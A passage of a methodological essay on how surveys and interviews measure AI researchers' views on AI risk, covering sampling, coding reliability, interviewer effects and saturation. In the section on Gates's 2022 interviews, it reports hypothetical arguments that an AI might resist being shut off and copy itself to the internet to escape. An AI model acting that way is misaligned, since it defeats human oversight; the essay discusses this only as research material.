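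Participants also offered explanations for the divide. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one sceptical argument after another fail. Sceptics pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. Others noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. A tick-box survey could have found the divide but would not have produced these explanations, which a later study could test.

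### How much weight 20 out of 25 will bear

Twenty out of 25 is 80%, and it is tempting to read this as "80% of leading AI researchers". Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the figure would be imprecise. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval around a proportion *p̂* from *n* people is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

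where *z* is 1.96. With *p̂* = 0.8 and *n* = 25, the interval runs from about 61% to 91%. The true share could be a modest majority or nearly everyone.

The sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger. About 14% of those invited took part, close to ESPAI's response rate, but the team had picked the invitees for their connection to the subject. Someone who thinks automated AI research is unrealistic has less reason to spend an hour discussing it. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, acknowledge a similar problem in their study of whether AI safety and ethics researchers value research on human subjects. Ten of the 17 researchers they interviewed already had direct or related experience of such research.

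The interview itself may also have raised the number. By the time participants compared this risk with others, they had spent most of the conversation on automated AI research. The question just before the comparison asked whether they saw any risks from automated AI research, or ways in which it might be "significantly amplifying other risks". The most common concern in the transcripts was that it would amplify other risks, which the question had suggested. Many participants may have believed this already, since it is an obvious worry about a technology that speeds up AI development.

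The topic did not determine the answers, though. The guide asked an open question about how worried people were "compared to other AI risks", and several participants, mostly academics, expressed little concern. Yet AI researchers seldom bring up such subjects unprompted. In the UCL survey, whose open question mentioned no particular danger, existential risk and the four codes closest to it accounted for at most 12% of replies. The UCL team asked for a single greatest worry and had a much broader sample, so the two figures would differ anyway. But the gap is still a good reason not to treat the 80% as a measure of what preoccupies researchers in the field.

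A future study could estimate how much the interview topic affects the answers. The invitation would mention only "the future of AI", and the interviewer would start by asking which risks from AI are most urgent and why. The finding would be much stronger if automated AI research came up in most interviews before the interviewer mentioned it.

The divide between company and university researchers is based on even fewer people. Suppose six of the seven company researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path to automation. If the two groups held the same views, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Recruitment could also have contributed to the divide, for instance if more of the company researchers came through the safety training programme and more of the academics through the workshops. The published list of participants gives their type of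 employer but not how the team found them.

The interviewees' accounts are better evidence for the divide than the number of people on each side, because researchers on both sides described it and broadly agreed about what each workplace rewards. But much of this testimony was about other people's opinions, and the survey of language researchers by Michael and colleagues showed that people in a field can badly misjudge what their colleagues think. Some participants also did not fit the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher thought the change would be gradual.

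### Whether another reader would sort the answers the same way

Field coded the transcripts alone, so the team could not calculate how often a second coder would have agreed, as the paper acknowledges. Bo and colleagues had one author draft the categories and two others code independently to refine them, which at least reveals disagreements.

Suppose two coders go through 100 passages and mark each one that expresses a worry about losing control of AI.

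| | Second coder marks it | Second coder does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder marks it | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| First coder does not | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

They agree on 85 passages. But two people who marked about half the passages by tossing coins would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement, 0.85, and *p_e* is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each coder uses the category. By chance, both would mark a passage with probability 0.48 × 0.47, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.52 × 0.53. These add up to 0.50, so

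$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70$$

The coders have achieved 70% of the agreement possible beyond chance, which is a kappa of 0.70. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) calls a kappa between 0.60 and 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "excellent". These labels are conventions, and the coders still disagree on 15 passages.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. In the UCL survey, 3.4% of replies were coded as existential risk. A second coder who never used that code would have agreed with the first on 96.6% of replies, but kappa would be zero. However, *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that very uneven categories can produce a low kappa even when coders agree on nearly everything, and recommends reporting several measures together.

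*Credibility Matters* (2026), a study of people who promote cryptocurrencies, gives an idea of how closely coders agree on real interviews. Two people coded 120 transcript segments using 36 possible themes and agreed on 82% of their decisions. Their agreement with coding done with a language model's help was only 58% and 62%. This lower agreement does not by itself show that the model-assisted coding is worse.

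Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested this with 2,560 messages that teachers had written to an AI system. Three trained people and five language models sorted the messages into 72 categories. The people agreed with one another much more than with the models. An education researcher then compared pairs of codings without knowing who or what had produced them, and preferred the human and machine versions about equally often. For several categories, the human coders had agreed on a reading that the researcher rejected. The result depends on one expert's judgement, but it shows that coders can share a mistake. A high kappa is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't establish that the categories are valid.

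Field and colleagues' use of Claude to code interviews may also have biased their charts comparing company researchers with academics. The sample prompt in their appendix includes the participant's type of employer along with the transcript, and the other prompts may have too. A person or language model that associates academics with scepticism may read an ambiguous remark as sceptical, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Leaving the employer out of the prompt would have been an easy precaution, though transcripts often reveal it.

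Some of the study's results seem to depend on how the team counted. The abstract reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep advanced systems increasingly to themselves. In the body of the paper, ten of the 20 who addressed the question clearly expected this, and adding the six who would not choose makes only 16. The abstract also lists the concentration of power among the most frequently raised concerns, but in the body it appears in six transcripts, compared with 18 and 17 for the two leading concerns. The abstract may use broader categories. A second coder working from written definitions would probably have caught these differences before publication.

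Participants already had the chance to review their quotations. To check validity, the team could have also shown each participant the category they had been assigned ("we have you down as expecting internal use only"). This would have taken a minute and let the person best placed to spot a misreading correct it.

### What people say to an interviewer

People may say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. *Social desirability bias in qualitative health research* adds that some tend to agree with whatever the interviewer suggests, because agreeing takes less effort than working out an answer. According to *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, good rapport may encourage people to be accurate, but also to adjust their answers to suit the interviewer.

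In Field and colleagues' study, participants could easily have guessed what the interviewers thought. Before the first question, the interviewer read aloud a script that named David Krueger as the project's supervisor. Krueger had been one of McLean's named interviewees and had described the point at which AI can do AI research as a critical threshold. A participant who knew this, or who had met the interviewer through the safety training programme, might have exaggerated their concern out of politeness. But a sympathetic listener may also have made some academics more honest, if they do risk ridicule for discussing the subject at work. The transcripts alone cannot show which effect was larger.

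Interviewers also influence answers without meaning to. *Qualitative Interview Studies of Working Mechanisms in Electronic Health* describes a woman who interviewed a man about a health programme and got short, disappointing replies. She later realised she had been afraid he would see her as a typical woman, too interested in feelings. She had rushed through the questions and partly answered some for him. An interviewer who is nervous about seeming naive to a famous AI researcher could easily do the same.

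People who are pressed for an answer may give one they don't believe. McLean's participants were often so unsure how AI might cause a disaster that McLean asked them for at least a plausible-sounding story. Vael Gates presented arguments during interviews, so the replies are partly reactions to those arguments. Readers can judge these effects only if the published report includes the interviewer's questions as well as the answers.

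Authors can also shape the results through their choice of quotations. Field and colleagues recorded between 17 and 25 hours of conversation, and a paper has room for only a few minutes of it. Their paper quotes one company researcher, Participant 6, on at least six subjects. This participant said, for example, that academics seem "less clued in" than much of the public. Authors tend to give vivid speakers more space than careful ones. They can limit the problem by stating how many people held each quoted view and by quoting someone who disagreed.

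McLean is frank about how much interpretation was involved. For example, one chart shows how many major breakthroughs the participants thought human-level AI would need, but McLean asked only some of them and inferred the others' answers from "the vibe of the conversation".

People also speak more freely when they trust that nobody will identify them, but anonymity has become harder to guarantee. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic released 1,250 interviews in which its AI system had asked professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work, and linked six of them to specific publications. In several cases, the follow-up questions that make interviews informative had also drawn out the details that made a project recognisable. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed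 to the public release of their transcripts. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found a likely match for 43. In mock interviews based on real people, they found that masking names and other obvious identifiers usually failed to stop AI systems from identifying the person.

AI researchers are especially easy to identify, because their field is small and their work is public. An employee who doubts their company's safety plans may keep quiet if a description of their current project would identify them. Field and colleagues promised to delete the recordings, and eventually the anonymised transcripts too. This protects participants, but nobody else can then recode the interviews to check the results. One compromise is to let a second, independent coder work through the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement before the team deletes them.

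### When to stop interviewing

Interviewers usually justify their sample size by citing saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) traces the idea to a 1967 book by Glaser and Strauss, and quotes a complaint that researchers mostly declare saturation without showing that they reached it.

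Studies have found that it takes fairly few interviews to reach saturation, the point at which further interviews add little new. In one set of 60 interviews in West Africa, the first six contained 70% of all the themes and the first twelve contained 92%. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022) reviewed 23 articles and found that studies typically reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, mainly when the participants were similar and the aims were narrow.

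In *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) reexamined five health studies with 30 to 70 interviews each. They found 90% of the codes within the first 15 to 23 interviews, but new codes kept appearing until the last interview or close to it. Most of the late codes were variations on ideas the researchers already had. Studies with looser interview guides and inductive coding needed more interviews, and Field and colleagues used both.

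Percentages like these use the number of themes found by the end of the study as their denominator, so any study reaches 100% when it stops, however many themes it has missed. Guest and colleagues therefore propose a running check. The team counts the themes in the first few interviews, then counts the new themes in the next two or three, and divides the second number by the first. If the first six interviews contain 40 themes and the next few add only two, the rate of new information is 2 / 40, or 5%, and the team can report that it stopped at that level.

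The right number of interviews also depends on their purpose. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) suggests about 9 interviews to find the main themes, 24 to understand what people mean by them, and 20 to 40 at each site to find themes shared across several sites. If companies and universities count as separate sites, seven company researchers and nine academics are enough for a first look at what each group thinks, but too few for a full comparison.

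Interviewers can easily miss a view that few people hold. If 3% of a field holds it, the chance that none of 25 randomly chosen people does is 0.97²⁵, or about 47%. According to a calculation that Guest and colleagues cite, a researcher would need 29 random participants for an 80% chance of hearing at least twice a view that 10% of the population holds. Interviewers who deliberately look for dissenters can find rare views sooner.

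That same search for variety is one reason interviews are a poor guide to how common a view is. A team that seeks out sceptics will have a larger share of them in its sample than there is in the field. McLean chose participants partly for diversity of opinion, but everyone approached took the existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. In *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a discussion of the results on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the group leaned towards the leading AI companies and people close to the funder Open Philanthropy. Another replied that McLean had never claimed the sample was representative.

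Saturation does not correct such a tilt, because it depends only on whether a theme has come up before. A worry adds one theme to the list whether one person mentions it or twenty do. The team could therefore reach saturation and still not know whether a given worry is typical of the field.

Counting the people who mention a theme doesn't solve the problem either, because those who don't mention it may still agree with it. In Field and colleagues' study, the idea that limited computing power might slow automated research came up in 11 interviews. The other 14 participants may have thought it unimportant, or the conversation may have turned to other topics. McLean warns readers that "N respondents held view X" means at least N. Seven of the 17 safety experts expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, and four leaned towards something quite different. The other six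 could have made either view the more common one.

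## What direct comparisons of surveys and interviews show

No published study appears to have compared the two methods cleanly by randomly assigning AI researchers to an interview or a questionnaire and asking both groups the same questions. Such a study would need nearly 400 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference on a yes-or-no question. The closest substitute is from 2022, when Vael Gates interviewed and the ESPAI team surveyed authors from the same two conferences, a few months apart. Experiments on people other than AI researchers show more clearly how a live interviewer affects answers.

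### Two studies of the same authors

Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and early March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 came from a random selection of submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and the other five were outside recommendations. Gates (2022) writes in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that those five were generally more senior and had thought about AI alignment an unusual amount.

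ESPAI drew on the same pool that summer. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team took everyone who had published at the two conferences in 2021 and randomly divided them between ESPAI and another group's survey. It contacted about 4,271 people, and 738 (17%) answered between June and August.

The interviews took 40 to 60 minutes over Zoom. In a talk at Stanford, Gates (2022) said that the first email to researchers left out risks from advanced AI, to avoid biasing the sample. Interviewers began by asking researchers what most excited and worried them about AI. The first of three core questions was when, if ever, AI would have the mental abilities to do a job such as a chief executive's. The other two were whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether such systems would have an incentive to stop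 people from shutting them off. For each of these two, interviewers also asked whether that would be dangerous.

Gates illustrated the arguments with an AI chief executive that notices its plans fail whenever people switch it off. When interviewees said that people could physically stop an AI, Gates often replied that a system as clever as a person might foresee this and copy itself to the internet, so many of the later answers are reactions to a debate. In the notes published with the first transcripts, Gates compares the interviewer's role to therapy, "which is also about changing beliefs and behaviors", and recommends the transcripts to people who want to do outreach to AI researchers.

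*“AI Risk Discussions” website* (2023), which announced the full results, credits Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang with tagging the transcripts. Gates corrected some tags but did not check them all. The table lists the results beside the closest ESPAI questions. ESPAI combined both arguments in one question, using a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and asked whether it "points at an important problem".

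| Subject | Gates's interviews | ESPAI 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| When very capable AI will arrive | Of 96 people, 23 mentioned a time within 50 years, 29 mentioned 50 to 200 years, and 21 said only that it would never happen | The average forecast reached a 50% chance after 37 years |
| The two arguments about danger | 55 of 95 accepted the one about designers' intentions at some point, and 55 of 91 the one about shutting systems off | 82% said the combined argument pointed at a problem of at least moderate importance |
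| Working on the problem | 13 of the 55 who discussed it were potentially interested | 27% called such work more valuable than work on other AI problems, and 40% less valuable |

Gates did not ask for a probability of extinction, so the interviews offer no check on ESPAI's best-known figure.

### Why the answers differ

The interviewees seem to have expected advanced AI later than the survey respondents did. Of 96 interviewees, 23 mentioned a time within 50 years. Another 16 gave a very wide range without mentioning such a time, and including them brings the total to only 39. But a date mentioned in conversation doesn't show how likely the person thinks other dates are. Someone who says "perhaps 80 years" may still see a one-in-four chance within 37 years, and ESPAI's average includes that chance.

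The wording could also account for the gap. Gates described systems that might "replace all current human jobs", while the 37-year forecast comes from a question about every task. ESPAI's forecast for every occupation that year was 142 years. The interviewees' most common answer, 50 to 200 years, is what one might expect from a question about jobs. ESPAI respondents were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, whereas Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period and some interviewees mentioned it. In April and May, between the two studies, companies released several impressive models. All these differences would make the survey's dates earlier, whatever the effect of talking to an interviewer.

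For the argument about designers' intentions, the figure was 82% in the survey and 58% in the interviews. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, since the margin of error on the 58% is about ten points. But a researcher who thinks the problem is important and expects it to be solved in the normal course of AI development would tick "very important" in ESPAI. In the interviews, that expectation was one of the most common reasons for rejecting the argument. ESPAI's scale also offered three options for yes and two for no.

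The size of the gap depends on which responses count as agreement. Counting only the ESPAI respondents who called the problem "very important" or "among the most important" gives 58%, the same as the interview figure. The interview figure also depends on what counts as acceptance. Gates's team counted people as accepting an argument if they accepted it at any point in the conversation, even if they also rejected it. Of the 95 people who discussed designers' intentions, 55 accepted the argument at some point and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Counting only those who never rejected it would have given at most 39%.

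These mixed answers are among the most useful results of the interviews. They fit Zaller and Feldman's view that people hold considerations on both sides of an issue, and a tick-box question would not have recorded them. But they are hard to interpret when the interviewer was suggesting considerations. A researcher who first dismissed the argument and then conceded a point to Gates is counted as accepting it, and so is one who accepted it immediately and later had doubts.

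Differences between the two samples are less likely to explain the results, since both samples came mostly from the same conferences. The people who agreed to take part may still have differed. An interview takes about three times as long as ESPAI's 15-minute questionnaire, and 38 of the 97 interviewees were PhD students. The five interviewees who were recommended have little effect on the results, because even if all five accepted an argument, removing them would lower the share of interviewees who accepted it by only about two percentage points.

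Five to six months later, Gates's team emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) had taken new action at work because of it. The team did not ask in which direction their beliefs had changed. People who had never accepted the argument about designers' intentions were more likely to report an effect than people who had (about 60% compared with 45%). Since about half of those who replied said the interview had changed their beliefs, it is a poor measure of what they believed beforehand. The answers to Gates's opening questions are a safer measure, because they came before the arguments.

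### Explaining what a question means

An interviewer can clear up a misunderstanding without arguing. In standardised interviewing, the usual practice in large surveys, interviewers read each question word for word and leave the respondent to interpret it. Frederick Conrad and Michael Schober tested an alternative called conversational interviewing, in which interviewers read the same question but may then explain in their own words what the survey's designers meant.

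In *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, Conrad and Schober describe laboratory experiments in which people answered questions about fictional situations, so the researchers knew the correct answers. One question was about purchases of household furniture. If the receipt was for an end table, people nearly always answered correctly in both standardised and conversational interviews. In awkward cases, such as a receipt for a floor lamp, which the survey's official definition excludes, 28% of answers were correct in standardised interviews and 87% in conversational ones. The conversational interviews took more than three times as long.

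Such awkward cases might be rare in people's own lives. To find out, Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, had professional interviewers call 227 Americans twice, about a week apart, and ask the same ten questions about housing and purchases. Everyone's first interview was standardised. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 118 people to another standardised interview and 109 to a conversational one.

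| | Second interview standardised | Second interview conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed from the first interview | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| Reported purchases that fitted the official definitions, first interview | 56% | 58% |
| The same, second interview | 57% | 95% |

One respondent said in both interviews that five people lived in the home. When the second interviewer explained that a sister away at college did not count, the respondent changed the answer to four. The first interviewer had also heard about the sister, but could only ask what the respondent thought the answer was.

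Respondents rarely asked for such help. In a subsample of recorded calls, interviewers gave 96% of the explanations without being asked, even though they had encouraged people to ask. Some people may be embarrassed to admit confusion about an everyday word, and others misunderstand a question without noticing. A link to a definition on a web form would not help the second group.

In the recorded calls, conversational interviewers gave an accurate definition for 116 of the 121 questions on which they offered one. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) tested the technique in a national face-to-face survey and found better answers without a substantial increase in differences between interviewers. These results address the common objection that conversational interviewers might mislead people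 or introduce their own biases.

All these questions had factual answers, whereas surveys of AI researchers mostly ask for opinions and forecasts. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) covered both factual and opinion questions. At the end of a telephone survey about the American economy, interviewers asked 490 people ten of the questions again, using either the conversational or the standardised technique, chosen at random. For factual questions, 9.0% of answers changed with the conversational technique and 6.8% with the standardised one. For opinion questions, the figures were 27.8% and 19.7%.

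Hubbard and colleagues take the extra changes as a sign of better understanding. This is well supported for facts, since the earlier experiment showed that the new answers fitted the definitions better. It is less certain for opinions, where no definition settles which answer is right. Most of the effect came from explaining the answer options, such as what "extremely risky" meant. With these explanations, 40% of answers changed, compared with 23% in standardised interviews. Explaining the question itself made no significant difference (20% compared with 17%). Some people may have kept the same opinion and changed their answer only because the interviewer had redefined the scale.

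AI researchers are better educated than the people in these experiments. In the study of 227 Americans, the effect on changed answers did not depend on education, but only 26 of them had postgraduate degrees. A better reason to expect a similar benefit for AI researchers is that questions about advanced AI contain many terms whose scope is unclear. Respondents to ESPAI have to decide whether "every task" includes plumbing, or running a company for a decade. An interviewer could tell them what the team meant, if the team had decided. AI Impacts did give ESPAI respondents an optional box for comments on how they had interpreted each set of questions, but such comments can reveal a misunderstanding only after the person has answered.

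### Careless and overconfident answers

An interviewer can also catch a mistake, such as a probability that falls over time, but a web form can flag it automatically. A live interviewer doesn't guarantee a considered answer either. In the experiment by Hubbard and colleagues, about a fifth of opinion answers changed when trained interviewers asked the same questions twice, in a standardised way, during a single phone call. Fatigue may explain part of the change, since the first part of the call took a median of 34 minutes. A long interview with a busy researcher carries the same risk.

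Some of the best evidence on expert forecasts comes from energy research, where teams have asked engineers and scientists what technologies will cost in 2030. The experts give a middle estimate and two outer ones, the 10th and 90th percentiles, which they expect the true cost to fall below with a 10% and a 90% chance. Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, measured uncertainty as

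$$\frac{p_{90} - p_{10}}{p_{50}}$$

An expert who answers $3,800, $4,900 and $6,500 per kilowatt has an uncertainty of 0.55, close to the average of 0.58 in the data. A smaller number means the expert is more confident.

Their study combined 55 experts who answered online with 12 who filled in a paper form at a meeting in person. It provided little evidence about the effect of the setting, because the in-person group supplied only 3% of the estimates and had answered about one type of reactor and one level of research funding. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini made a broader comparison in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, which pooled 16 studies with 169 experts on five energy technologies. Experts questioned in person gave wider ranges and more optimistic best-case costs than those who answered online or by mail.

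The wider ranges are probably an improvement, because Nemet and colleagues describe overconfidence as a persistent problem in such studies. An interviewer can ask what could make costs end up far below the middle estimate, which someone filling in a form alone may never consider. But nobody randomly assigned these experts to a setting. The researchers adjusted for the experts' backgrounds and features of the surveys, but the teams that travelled to meet experts may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they trained the experts to think about probabilities. The true costs in 2030 are also still unknown, so we can't yet tell whether the wider ranges are more accurate.

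Energy experts resemble AI researchers more than the American public does, because they were forecasting technology in their own field. If the pattern holds for AI, interviews would produce a wider gap than web forms between the years given for a 10% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The effect on the middle estimate is harder to predict. Cost per kilowatt is much better defined than HLMI, so some of the benefit of interviewing AI researchers might come from agreeing on what they are forecasting.

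### Pressure to please

Surveys on sensitive subjects such as drug use and sexual behaviour have generally found that people admit more to a computer than to an interviewer. Conrad and Schober expected privacy to also make people more willing to seek help with confusing terms, and built a computerised questionnaire in which people could click on a term to see its definition. Some respondents looked up definitions very willingly, which suggests that people are reluctant to ask an interviewer partly for social reasons.

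How much this matters for AI researchers depends on whether they find the subject sensitive. Most of Gates's interviewees seem to have felt they had little to hide, since 72 of the 82 who replied to the follow-up agreed to have their anonymised transcripts published. Academics who fear ridicule and company employees with doubts about their employer have more reason to prefer a form, though a form is not perfectly private either. AI Impacts told ESPAI respondents that the survey software would report their location and IP address, although the published data would be anonymous.

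Interviewees may also agree with a friendly interviewer to be polite, which is a different problem from hiding an embarrassing fact. Gates's follow-up contains a hint of this. Of the 13 people who had said they might be interested in alignment research, 11 later answered a question about whether they had taken any new action at work, and none reported doing so. A quarter of those who had said they were not interested did report a new action. If the 11 had been as likely to act as that group, there would have been about a 4% chance that none of them did. Some of the 13 may therefore have expressed interest mainly out of politeness. But this was one of many comparisons the team made, and most of the 13 had said they would first need to learn more or find a specific problem to work on.

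The interviewer also avoided this question with people who thought advanced AI would never happen or who rejected the arguments, to spare them frustration. The 13 interviewees are therefore 24% of those who discussed it but 13% of all interviewees. With a web form, everyone the question was meant for would have seen it, including those it might frustrate.

### Who takes part and who sorts the answers

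Surveys can reach far more people for the same effort. Gates spent roughly 80 hours interviewing 97 researchers. ESPAI's 738 respondents spent a total of about 185 hours on the questionnaire, without an interviewer. With more people, a team can compare groups such as company and university researchers. Gates had only 21 people working purely in industry for such a comparison.

In principle, though, an interviewer can choose people from the same list as a survey does, and Gates came closer to this than most interviewers of AI researchers. Personal contact may also keep people involved once they have agreed. Gates's follow-up email got replies from 95% of recipients, while 17% of invited authors answered ESPAI, but the follow-up went only to people who had already taken part and asked three yes-or-no questions. Conversational interviewing does not seem to make many people drop out either. In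 the study of 227 Americans, 83% of those due a conversational second interview took part, compared with 90% of those due a standardised one. The difference could be due to chance, and all of them had already agreed to two interviews.

Closed questions also avoid inconsistent coding. Gates's team had this problem even with a simple fact, the area of AI in which each person worked. The team labelled people's areas once from their interviews and again from their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and the two sets of labels did not match closely. Conclusions about which areas were most sceptical depended on which labels were used. Among those labelled as working in deep learning, 55% never accepted the argument about designers' intentions when the labels came from interviews, compared with 35% when they came from online profiles.

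## Using surveys and interviews together

Interviews are most useful to a survey team before the questionnaire goes out, when the team can still change a confusing question. Interviews afterwards can help explain the answers. The team can also ask people for their reasons in the questionnaire itself, which provides some of the information an interview would.

### Testing the questions aloud

In a cognitive interview, a volunteer answers draft survey questions while saying aloud what each one seems to mean and how they are choosing an answer. AI Impacts tested ESPAI's questions this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that such interviews found in a draft survey on how much harm 24 risks from AI might cause within five years. The draft counted a financial loss of more than $10 billion as "catastrophic". When six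 experts worked through it aloud, the team learned that this threshold was too low compared with the other levels of harm. Some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year, so an expert could have put the chance of a catastrophe near 100% just by expecting current losses to continue.

The team raised the threshold to $100 billion, but the level below, "severe", still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion did not belong to any level. The team noticed the gap but accepted it because a sixth level would have made the survey harder to answer.

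Six volunteers are also too few to find every fault. If a share *q* of respondents would misread a question, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen volunteers misreads it is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If one respondent in ten would misread a question, the chance that a pilot includes at least one person who misreads it is 47% with six volunteers and 88% with twenty. The real chance of finding the fault is lower, because people can misread a question without saying anything that reveals it. After piloting their survey, Saeri and colleagues kept a question about harm to AI systems, although none of the survey's ten areas of harm covered AI systems. Experts' written comments later showed that they had struggled with the question, and the researchers left its results out of their main charts. LEAP's researchers dropped a question about AI in schools from their analysis because of "substantial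 misinterpretations".

Researchers can also take their survey questions from earlier interviews, as Field did with Gates's interviews. The respondents therefore judged arguments that people in their field actually make.

### Asking for reasons during the survey

LEAP's panellists answer five or six questions a month and explain each forecast in writing. Murphy and colleagues recruited AI researchers who were highly cited or had written top-rated papers, leading economists, staff at AI companies, and policy researchers. Experts receive about $167 for each survey. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 16 for ESPAI, and their explanations averaged 92 words.

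These explanations show what a forecast is based on, and they can reveal that a panellist misread the question. The question asked how many panellists would report rapid progress, so a panellist who wrote only about how likely such progress was had probably given the wrong kind of number. But nobody can ask a follow-up question, and a reason written to fill a box may not be the one that led to the forecast.

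Many people decline to take part in such a demanding survey, or drop out. Of the roughly 4,000 people on LEAP's main lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. The number of participating experts fell by 23% between the first survey and the second, then by 4% between the second and the third.

Murphy and colleagues had enough information about the people they invited to LEAP to compare them with those who took part. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while employees of top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. When the researchers weighted the responses so that the panel resembled the invitation list on these and several other traits, the results hardly changed. This check is stronger than comparing age or country, because ties to effective altruism are more closely related to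 opinions about AI. The high share of respondents with such ties is therefore unlikely to have driven LEAP's results. The check is less reassuring about company staff, because weighting assumes that the few who responded think like their colleagues who did not.

A standing panel can also show whether the same people change their minds. In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey about the size of AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists gave probabilities for levels on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of participants moved by no more than one point. The 74% figure is weak evidence of stability, because one point is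 the difference between credit cards and electricity. If most people's forecasts lay between 7 and 9 to begin with, many would have stayed within a point of their old answer even if they had given another panellist's answer the second time. The correlation between people's answers in the two rounds would be more informative.

### Measuring what respondents know

Field's survey tested another possible explanation for people's answers, that they disagree about risk because some don't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those invited had written papers for the NeurIPS conference, but he also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge. Academics made up 66% of respondents, industry staff 16% and safety researchers 9%, or about ten people.

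Participants rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem (making AI systems act as people intend), and 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight" (how people can supervise AI systems on work that is hard for them to check). The least concerned participants were the least familiar with such concepts, and Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start by explaining them.

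That conclusion holds only if learning the concepts makes people more concerned. People who are already concerned also have more reason to read about safety, and would learn its vocabulary that way. Some of the correlation may come from the ten or so safety researchers, who know the terms from their job and strongly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated. Recalculating the correlation for academics alone would help check this. A better test would be to explain the concepts to a random half of the participants before asking everyone about risk. Field randomly assigned participants one of four texts, but these were essays and a news article about AI or technology, not explanations of the concepts.

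In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least 20% must have agreed with both. These respondents may think the risks are real but exaggerated, or they may have ticked "agree" without much thought. Researchers could find out which only by interviewing them.

### Going back to the people who answered

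Researchers usually find interviewees after a survey by asking respondents to volunteer. Bo and colleagues recruited 17 of the 93 researchers who answered their survey this way, so their interviewees were probably people already engaged with its subject. Selecting interviewees at random from all respondents, and paying them to take part, would give a better picture of what the survey answers mean.

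A purely random draw may include few of the people whose answers most need explaining, such as those who put the risk of extinction at 0% or 90%, or agree with statements that seem to conflict. The team can interview more of them, as long as it corrects for this when it counts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents gave contradictory answers, and the team interviews 20 of these and 40 of the other 900. It finds that 12 of the 20 misread a question, and so did 4 of the 40. The estimate for the whole survey is

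$$\frac{100 \times 0.6 + 900 \times 0.1}{1{,}000} = 15\%$$

Simply adding up the interviews would have given 16 out of 60, or 27%.

The interviews should take place within days of the survey, while people still remember what they were thinking. The interviewer should show people their answers and ask what they had in mind before mentioning any contradiction, because people who know that their answers conflict may invent a way to reconcile them.

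### Showing experts each other's answers

Researchers can also let respondents learn from one another. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds without meeting. After each round they see how the others answered and why, with names removed, and can revise their own answers.

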